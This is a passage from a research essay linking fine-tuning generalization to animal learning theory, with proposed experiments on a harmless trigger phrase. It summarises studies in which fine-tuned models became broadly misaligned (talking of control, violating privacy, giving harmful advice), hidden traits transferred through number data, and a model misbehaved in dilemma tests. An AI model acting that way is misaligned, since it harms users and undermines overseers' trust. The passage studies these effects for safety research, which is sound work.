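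Steering is good evidence that these directions can cause and suppress harmful answers, but weaker evidence that one persona explains the whole pattern. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's mixture of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues found that harmfulness fell with distance in fine-tuned models but, on average, not in models instructed to be evil. This difference also counts against one general persona.

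Either personas or a gradient centred on health advice could explain another of Wang and colleagues' results. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to make the insecure-code model behave well again, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Health advice is remote from code, which favours the persona explanation, but the health examples were close to much of the test, since about ten of the 44 questions were about health and others asked for advice of some kind.

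The toxic persona feature could be an early warning of misalignment. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared with more bad data. Measuring the feature this way still requires fine-tuning the model first, so this method can't predict misalignment from the data alone.

### Selecting a policy the model already has

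A related claim concerns policies, or ways of choosing responses to prompts, rather than characters. A model may contain a mixture of policies, and *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes that training can change which one the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. In its experiment, a model was first fine-tuned to contain such a mixture, then trained with reinforcement learning on questions with one of two formatting tags. Training with either tag lowered performance with the other to zero, although the questions were identical.

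A minimal version shows how this can happen. Let policy A answer correctly under the first tag and wrongly under the second, and let policy B do the reverse. If the model uses A with probability *w* = σ(*a*), where *a* is a single weight and σ the logistic function, its accuracy is *w* under the first tag and 1 − *w* under the second. The parameter gradients are *w*(1 − *w*) and −*w*(1 − *w*), which gives a tangent kernel of

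$$K = -w^2(1-w)^2.$$

At *w* = 0.5 the kernel is −0.0625, so every step that improves performance on one tag worsens it on the other. The two prompts' embeddings would be almost identical, so a prediction based on embedding distance would be nearly perfect transfer.

The researchers built this mixture deliberately and acknowledge that natural failures may look different. Still, the example shows that selection among policies is compatible with the tangent kernel. A weight that switches the whole model between policies affects many outputs at once, so it produces large kernel values, positive or negative, between prompts that look unrelated. The persona account could likewise describe which prompts and answers have large kernel values. It does conflict with distances that compare only the prompts.

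Training two models on different kinds of bad advice could separate the effect of a persona from the effect of distance. Suppose one model learns to give bad advice on car maintenance and another learns to give equally bad legal advice in the same tone. Both are then asked about bicycles and about renting a flat. If both have adopted the same persona, they should be about equally harmful on each topic, even if one topic produces more harmful answers than the other. If spillover depends on distance from the training topic, the car model should do relatively worse on bicycles and the legal model on renting. Both effects may well be present, and the size of this difference would then measure how much distance adds.

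### Spread that is narrower than expected

Predictions based on similarity can also overestimate spillover. Lampinen and Chaudhry tested what models can infer from new facts, using invented facts so that models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed to reverse a relation they had learned or to draw a simple logical conclusion from it. For example, a model might learn that Tarn's teacher is Velo and then be unable to name Velo's pupil. Models often used the same information better when it was in the prompt than when it was in the fine-tuning data, though fine-tuned models could make some reversals when these were part of a larger body of connected facts.

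The two sentences about Tarn and Velo use nearly the same words, so most distance measures would place them close together, but they need different answers. Training makes "Velo" more probable after a question about Tarn, and perhaps after similar questions, but the reversed question calls for "Tarn", which training never presented as the answer. A generalization gradient describes how a single response spreads, so it gives no reason to expect a new response that follows logically from the trained one.

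Lampinen and Chaudhry improved generalization from fine-tuning by putting the training facts in the model's prompt, having it reason about them, and adding that reasoning to the fine-tuning data. The model then trains on the inference directly instead of having to draw it from the facts alone.

However, statements can sometimes change behaviour without any demonstration. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The persona account easily explains this, since the sentences describe a character. It is harder to explain why the model could use this fact but not a reversed one, except that the prompt gave the model the same starting point as the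 training sentence, Pangolin's name.

Training on explanations can also generalize further than training on examples close to the test. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce misbehaviour in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required it to act in a dilemma rather than give advice. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

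This is hard to explain with a forecast that ranks training data only by closeness to the test. Reasons may teach something about the assistant's character, while solved cases teach what to do in those cases. Or the advice may have covered more varied situations, and the scattered examples widened generalization, as in Tenenbaum's calculation. A researcher could test these explanations by training on equally varied cases with and without the reasons.

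If users nearly always talk to one assistant persona, a change to its character should show in most conversations. If training meant to shape a model's character changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, that would be evidence against the persona account.

Training could still have such narrow effects if it spreads widely only when pretraining has already supplied a character that fits the examples, as it seems to have done with villains. Pretraining may not have supplied the character a developer wants, so training would have to build it one situation at a time. We could check this by comparing two harmless traits that start out equally rare in the model's answers, one typical of a familiar kind of character and the other an arbitrary combination of habits. After equally successful training on the same prompts, the familiar character's trait should spread further.

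## Experiments that would test the prediction

Forecasts based on similarity, rules and personas differ for the same fine-tuning data, so an experiment could distinguish between them. The obvious first step is to repeat Hanson's experiment with prompts in place of colours. However, language models differ from pigeons in ways that affect the generalization curve, and some features of animals' curves come from how experimenters measured them.

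### Adjusting for the learner and the measurement

An animal keeps learning during the test, so the order of the test stimuli can matter a lot. Behaviorist Book Club's *Stimulus generalization* describes an experiment by Stevenson in which pigeons saw the test colours in order from 538 to 586 nm, starting on the S+ side, and stopped responding after the first part of the session. When the colours ran the other way, the birds responded throughout. A model with frozen weights that gets each prompt in a fresh conversation has no such order effects.

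A researcher can also save copies of the model during training and test each copy as often as necessary. Animal experimenters can only approximate this. In a 1975 experiment that Behaviorist Book Club summarizes, experimenters replaced the 1,000 Hz training tone with one of six other tones on random trials each day, and each of these test trials also trained the animals slightly. The generalization gradient around the training tone grew steeper with training when that tone was the S+, the signal that a response would be reinforced.

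Closely spaced test stimuli can change an animal's curve too. Stevenson found flatter curves and a smaller peak shift with colours 2 nm apart than with colours 6 nm apart. Spacing can't change a frozen model's answers, but spacing that is too coarse can hide a shift. With prompts one level apart, a peak that moves by less than half a level will usually still appear to be at S+.

One training run with its own random seed corresponds to an individual bird. The seed determines such things as the order of the examples, and it can change the results a lot. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and found that, for some cognitive biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher score.

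Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are more alike than separate animals would be. To get variation closer to that between animals, a researcher could use the small Pythia models compared in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). Some of these models differ in their starting weights, and others in the order of their pretraining data.

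A first test should use a trait that a program can detect by matching text, rather than one that needs a judge model, so that the count is as objective as a count of a pigeon's pecks.

Unlike a laboratory pigeon, which has seen few coloured discs before its training, a model has been trained on enormous amounts of text before fine-tuning and may already connect the trait with some prompts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) offers a way to measure such connections. It puts five training examples in the untuned model's prompt, repeats this with five different draws of examples, and counts only the further change after fine-tuning as the effect of training.

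### Averages that hide abrupt changes

In *Effects of Averaging Data During Stimulus Generalization*, Migler (1964) trained two rats to press one key and then another for food. They had to wait at least six seconds between presses when a clicker ran at 2.5 clicks per second, but could press the second key at once when it ran at 45.8. Migler then tested six click rates in between, and the median wait shortened smoothly as the rate rose, like an ordinary generalization gradient.

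But at every click rate, the rats mostly either waited as they had learned to do for the slow clicker or pressed quickly as they had for the fast one, instead of waiting for intermediate times. The click rate changed only how often they did each. Collins later found, similarly, that pigeons mostly switched their pecking on and off.

Averaged learning curves have the same problem. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that a group's highest response rate is close to the share of bees that ever respond, multiplied by how consistently those bees respond. If 40% of bees never respond and the rest respond on 90% of trials, the group levels off at 54%, although no individual bee responds at that rate. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves, argues that averaging also hides how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. However, when Harris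 fitted curves to individual rats, he found that their responding often began late but then rose fairly gradually.

Training runs can split in the same way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that some abilities have two typical levels of performance across seeds, with few runs in between. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, nine fully fine-tuned models all learned to answer Michael in German, but six later dropped to 0% and stayed there, so the average no longer matched any of the nine. The results of any test of the gradient should therefore show each run separately.

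### A protocol with a harmless trait

Suppose we teach a model to end its answers with an arbitrary phrase, "Keep the lamp lit", when the user writes at a particular level of formality. Formality has nine levels, from 1 (very casual) to 9 (very formal), and level 5 is the S+.

To build the scale, we have a model not otherwise used in the experiment rewrite 1,300 everyday requests, such as how to remove a stain, at all nine levels. We use 1,000 requests for training and keep 300 for testing. All versions of a request should be about the same length, and no single word, such as "kindly", should appear only above a certain level, because the fine-tuned model could treat that word as a marker of the level.

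People then compare pairs of versions and choose the more formal one. We adjust the wording until they can distinguish neighbouring levels about equally well along the whole scale. Without this step, we might have the same problem Guttman and Kalish had with nanometres. The model must also represent the scale, so a simple classifier should be able to predict the level from the untuned model's activations. Before fine-tuning, the phrase should be about equally improbable at every level.

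Before training, we compute the distance between every two levels in four ways, using wording, embeddings, activations at one layer chosen in advance, and the tangent kernel for the log-odds of the phrase, and publish the forecasts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a regression on each test prompt's activations before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance in later alignment scores. But the researchers fitted it to scores from the fine-tuned model. We could fit such a regression to one training group and test whether it predicts the others.

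Every group trains on the 1,000 level 5 requests. A random 60% of the answers to these requests end with the phrase, so the rate can still be higher at another level. In the contrast data, 10% of the answers end with the phrase.

| Group | Added to the level 5 examples |
|---|---|
| S+ only | nothing |
| S+ only, longer | nothing, but twice as many training steps |
| Contrast below | 1,000 examples at level 4, 3 or 1 (three groups) |
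| Contrast above | 1,000 examples at level 6, 7 or 9 (three groups) |
| Remote contrast | 1,000 arithmetic problems |

We need two S+ only groups because adding contrast data also lengthens training. The shorter one trains on each level 5 example as often as the contrast groups do, and the longer one trains for as many steps as they do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss, so we should also compare saved copies that have reached the same loss on new level 5 requests.

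The S+ only models must learn the task before we can interpret a flat curve. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bees trained without an S− responded to a broad range of stimuli, but they had also learned only weakly and did not clearly prefer the S+ to some of its neighbours.

If the phrase becomes more common towards the formal end whichever side the contrast data are on, the model has probably learned to associate it with formality in general. Peak shift should instead go in opposite directions depending on whether the contrast data are below or above. Testing all the models on arithmetic problems would show whether the phrase has become more common everywhere. Tang and colleagues similarly measured how probable an animal's name became on prompts where it would be out of place.

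### What each account predicts

For kernel regression, let *x* be the number of levels beyond S+ on the side away from the contrast data, and let *D* be the distance from S+ to those data. The log-odds of 60% and 10% are 0.41 and −2.20. Their midpoint is −0.90, and half the gap between them is 1.30. If the features that all prompts share raise the phrase from its tiny starting probability equally at every level, its log-odds after training are

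$$f(x) = -0.90 + 1.30\,\frac{K(x)-K(x+D)}{1-K(D)}.$$

With a Gaussian kernel two levels wide, chosen only for illustration, the phrase should end these percentages of answers.

| Contrast data | Level 5 (S+) | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 60% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 53% |
| Level 3 | 60% | 72% | 66% | 51% | 38% |
| Level 1 | 60% | 59% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

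The real forecast would use the measured kernel. If that kernel had a sharp top, like Shepard's exponential, the peak would stay at level 5.

Spence's subtraction, with the same width and inhibition 0.6 times as high as excitation, also puts the peak at level 6 when the contrast data are at level 4 or 3, and at level 5 when they are at level 1. But subtracting can only lower the curve, so the peak should never exceed the 60% that the S+ only group shows at level 5. The phrase should also become less common at level 5, even though training still rewards it in 60% of answers there.

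Bayesian generalization leads to a different curve. Suppose the learner thinks that the phrase belongs to one unbroken stretch of levels. Under Shepard's assumptions, the distances *a* and *b* that the stretch extends below and above S+ have the joint distribution

$$p(a,b) = \frac{1}{\mu^2}\,e^{-(a+b)/\mu} = \frac{e^{-a/\mu}}{\mu}\cdot\frac{e^{-b/\mu}}{\mu}.$$

The two distances are therefore independent. Contrast data at level 4 rule out any stretch that extends that far down, but they don't change the chance that the stretch extends up to level 7. The curve above S+ should therefore be the same with or without contrast data. No level can be more likely than level 5, because every candidate stretch includes it.

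The persona account gives no numerical prediction here. On a natural reading, training on level 5 alone suggests a character who often uses the phrase, whoever is asking. Adding contrast data at level 4 would instead suggest a character who uses it only with more formal people, and who should therefore still use it at level 9.

| Account | Slope with S+ only | Peak with contrast data below S+ | Height of the peak |
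|---|---|---|---|
| Spence's subtraction | Falls on both sides | Level 6 with near contrast, level 5 with far contrast | Below 60% |
| Kernel regression | Follows the measured kernel, or flat if shared features dominate | Level 6 or 7 with near contrast, level 5 with far contrast | 90%, 72% or 60% in the example |
| Bayesian generalization | Falls on both sides from a sharp top | Always level 5 | 60% |
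| Persona account | Flat | None; a plateau up to level 9 | Not specified |

A rising curve alone would not show that the model had adopted a persona, since a model that had learned the rule "the more formal, the likelier" would produce the same curve. The lack of a peak also would not show that similarity plays no part. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift emerges when something hinders the use of a rule. To make a rule harder to use, the experiment could use a scale that has no name, such as a gradual change in the mixture of sentence patterns.

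If half the runs generalized by similarity and the other half by a rule, their average could peak at level 6 or 7 even though no single run did. The same could happen with averages over groups of people. Fifty answers to each of about 30 requests should be enough to distinguish prompts that sometimes produce the phrase from prompts that always do.

### How many answers and how many runs

In the example with contrast data at level 4, about 30 answers per level would distinguish 90% from 60%. A narrower kernel would produce a smaller difference. Suppose the phrase ends 52% of answers at level 5 and 58% at level 6. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed per level is

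$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.58\times0.42+0.52\times0.48\big]}{(0.58-0.52)^2} \approx 1{,}070.$$

The calculation treats all the answers as coming from one model. If they do, the result applies only to that training run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy on one standard language task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points across five seeds (a variance of 18.22). The difference between two levels within a run may vary less, because anything that raises or lowers the whole curve cancels out, but a pilot study would be needed to check this.

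If the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, five runs would give less than an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 6 points, even with unlimited answers from each. Ten runs would be enough with about 240 answers per level from each run, or 2,400 per level in total. One answer to each version of the 300 test requests would cover this. With nine groups, the whole experiment needs 90 training runs and 243,000 short answers, plus the repeated samples. That is a lot of runs, but each would take little compute with a small open model trained using LoRA.

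Researchers have to fix the comparison between levels 5 and 6 in advance, because the highest of nine noisy rates will often fall somewhere other than S+. They should also compare the forecasts' errors across all nine levels with those of simple baselines, such as a flat line and a straight slope.

### Fitting curves to existing data

Li and colleagues have released their data and fine-tuned models, so someone could test, without training any new models, whether harmfulness falls exponentially or as a Gaussian. The test would require sampling many answers to each prompt, fitting both curves to individual prompts, and choosing a layer in advance.

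Their use of cosine distance creates a subtler problem. If **u** and **v** are two activation vectors rescaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert \mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos), \qquad e^{-(1-\cos)/\mu} = e^{-\lVert \mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2/2\mu}.$$

The same curve is exponential in cosine distance and Gaussian in the straight-line distance between the rescaled vectors, so we can't say which shape is correct until we have fixed the distance scale by some other means. A more practical test is to fit an exponential and a Gaussian, both in cosine distance, to the nearest two thirds of the prompts and see which better predicts the harmfulness of the farthest third, an extrapolation developers need to make anyway.

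### Mixing the contrast data or adding them later

Another experiment could keep the examples the same and change only their order. Suppose every trait example comes from a user named Michael and has the same format as the contrast examples, which come from other users. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the format five times as salient as the name, each long block of trait data followed by a long block of contrast data closes a sixth of the gap between the name's strength and 1. After *n* such pairs of blocks, the name's strength is

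$$V_{\text{name}} = 1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n.$$

The predicted value is 0.17 after one pair of blocks, 0.52 after four and 0.84 after ten. Researchers could divide the same data into one, four or ten pairs of blocks and test the model on ordinary questions from Michael. Each block must be long enough for the model to finish learning it. The learning rate must also stay constant, because many training schedules reduce it over time, which would give the last blocks less effect.

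The rates could fall for every user if the model gradually forgets the trait during contrast training. Testing at the end of each block would distinguish forgetting from a change in which cue controls the trait. An increase in the rate for Michael during a block of contrast data would be especially interesting because it would resemble retrospective revaluation in animals.

### Changing the optimizer

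The evidence conflicts on whether transferring hidden traits requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences with several optimizers. Preferences passed from one model to another only with adaptive optimizers and low-rank training. Clarke and colleagues likewise failed to teach Gemma German with plain gradient descent at three learning rates. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, even when they trained all the weights, as long as the learning rate was much higher than for Adam. In their own setting, Blank and colleagues could not reproduce a similar result from other researchers.

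These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and tasks differ, but comparing optimizers at one shared learning rate would be unfair. It would be fairer to tune each optimizer until the phrase appears at the same rate at level 5, then compare how the phrase spreads. With plain gradient descent, the spread should follow the ordinary tangent kernel. With Adam, it should follow the version based on the signs of the gradients, at least early in training. If each optimizer's curve fits its own kernel better than the other's, that would be strong evidence for the kernel account, because the prompts and data are identical.

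Blank and colleagues also used a method that would make this test cleaner. They ran Adam for one pass through the data, recorded how much it scaled the step for each weight, and then used plain gradient descent with those scales held fixed. If *s_i* is the scale for weight *i*, the one-step rule applies with

$$K_s(x',x) = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

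This kernel includes Adam's unequal step sizes without the difficulty of step sizes that keep changing.

### Animal experiments suggested by fine-tuning

Clarke and colleagues' results suggest an experiment with rats. Every rat gets 60 rewarded trials with a bright light and a faint tone together. Each group also gets a different number of unrewarded trials with the light alone, interspersed among the rewarded ones. The rats are then tested with the tone alone. With saliences of 0.5 for the light and 0.1 for the tone, and a learning rate of 0.1, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the tone an associative strength of 0.16 with no unrewarded trials and up to 0.45 with many. A second set of groups could keep the total number of trials fixed and vary the share that are rewarded. As in the fine-tuned models, the response to the tone should be strongest at some intermediate share.

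Unrewarded trials also lengthen the time between rewards, which could affect learning on its own. Each group therefore needs a control group with the same time between rewards but no light during that time.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Jenkins and Sainsbury's feature-positive training mixed the two kinds of trial. *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition* compared mice that got food at the end of 10-second or 40-second cues, so the longer cue meant more unrewarded time for each piece of food. Cue duration changed how much the mice responded but not how fast they learned. However, the extra time was spent with the cue that predicted food, whereas the proposed experiment adds time with a competing cue. It is unclear whether anyone has varied the number of unrewarded light trials while keeping the number of rewarded compound trials fixed.

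The version with one, four or ten pairs of blocks would also work with animals, and would add a numerical prediction to existing experiments on retrospective revaluation.

The strong effect of prompt format on misalignment suggests training animals in one setting and measuring the whole generalization curve in another. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, the closest experiment found, tested people. It kept the context the same for some participants and changed it for others, and found no interaction between context and the trend of the curve. A changed background may matter less to people than a changed format does to a language model. To match a model trained on mixed data, the animal experiment would also need contrast trials. For example, pigeons could get food for pecking at green in one chamber but not in another. The experimenter would then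 measure their generalization curves for colour in a third chamber, while gradually making it more like the first.

Sun and colleagues' work on surprising texts suggests an experiment that varies the response instead of the stimulus. One group of rats could learn to press a lever, which rats readily do, and another to make an unusual movement, such as turning in a circle before pressing. Once both groups reached the same success rate with one tone, the experimenter would test them with other tones. If improbable responses spread further in animals too, the second group should have the wider generalization curve. Because the second group would also need more training, and longer training steepens animals' curves, some rats in the first group should continue training until they have had as many trials as the second.
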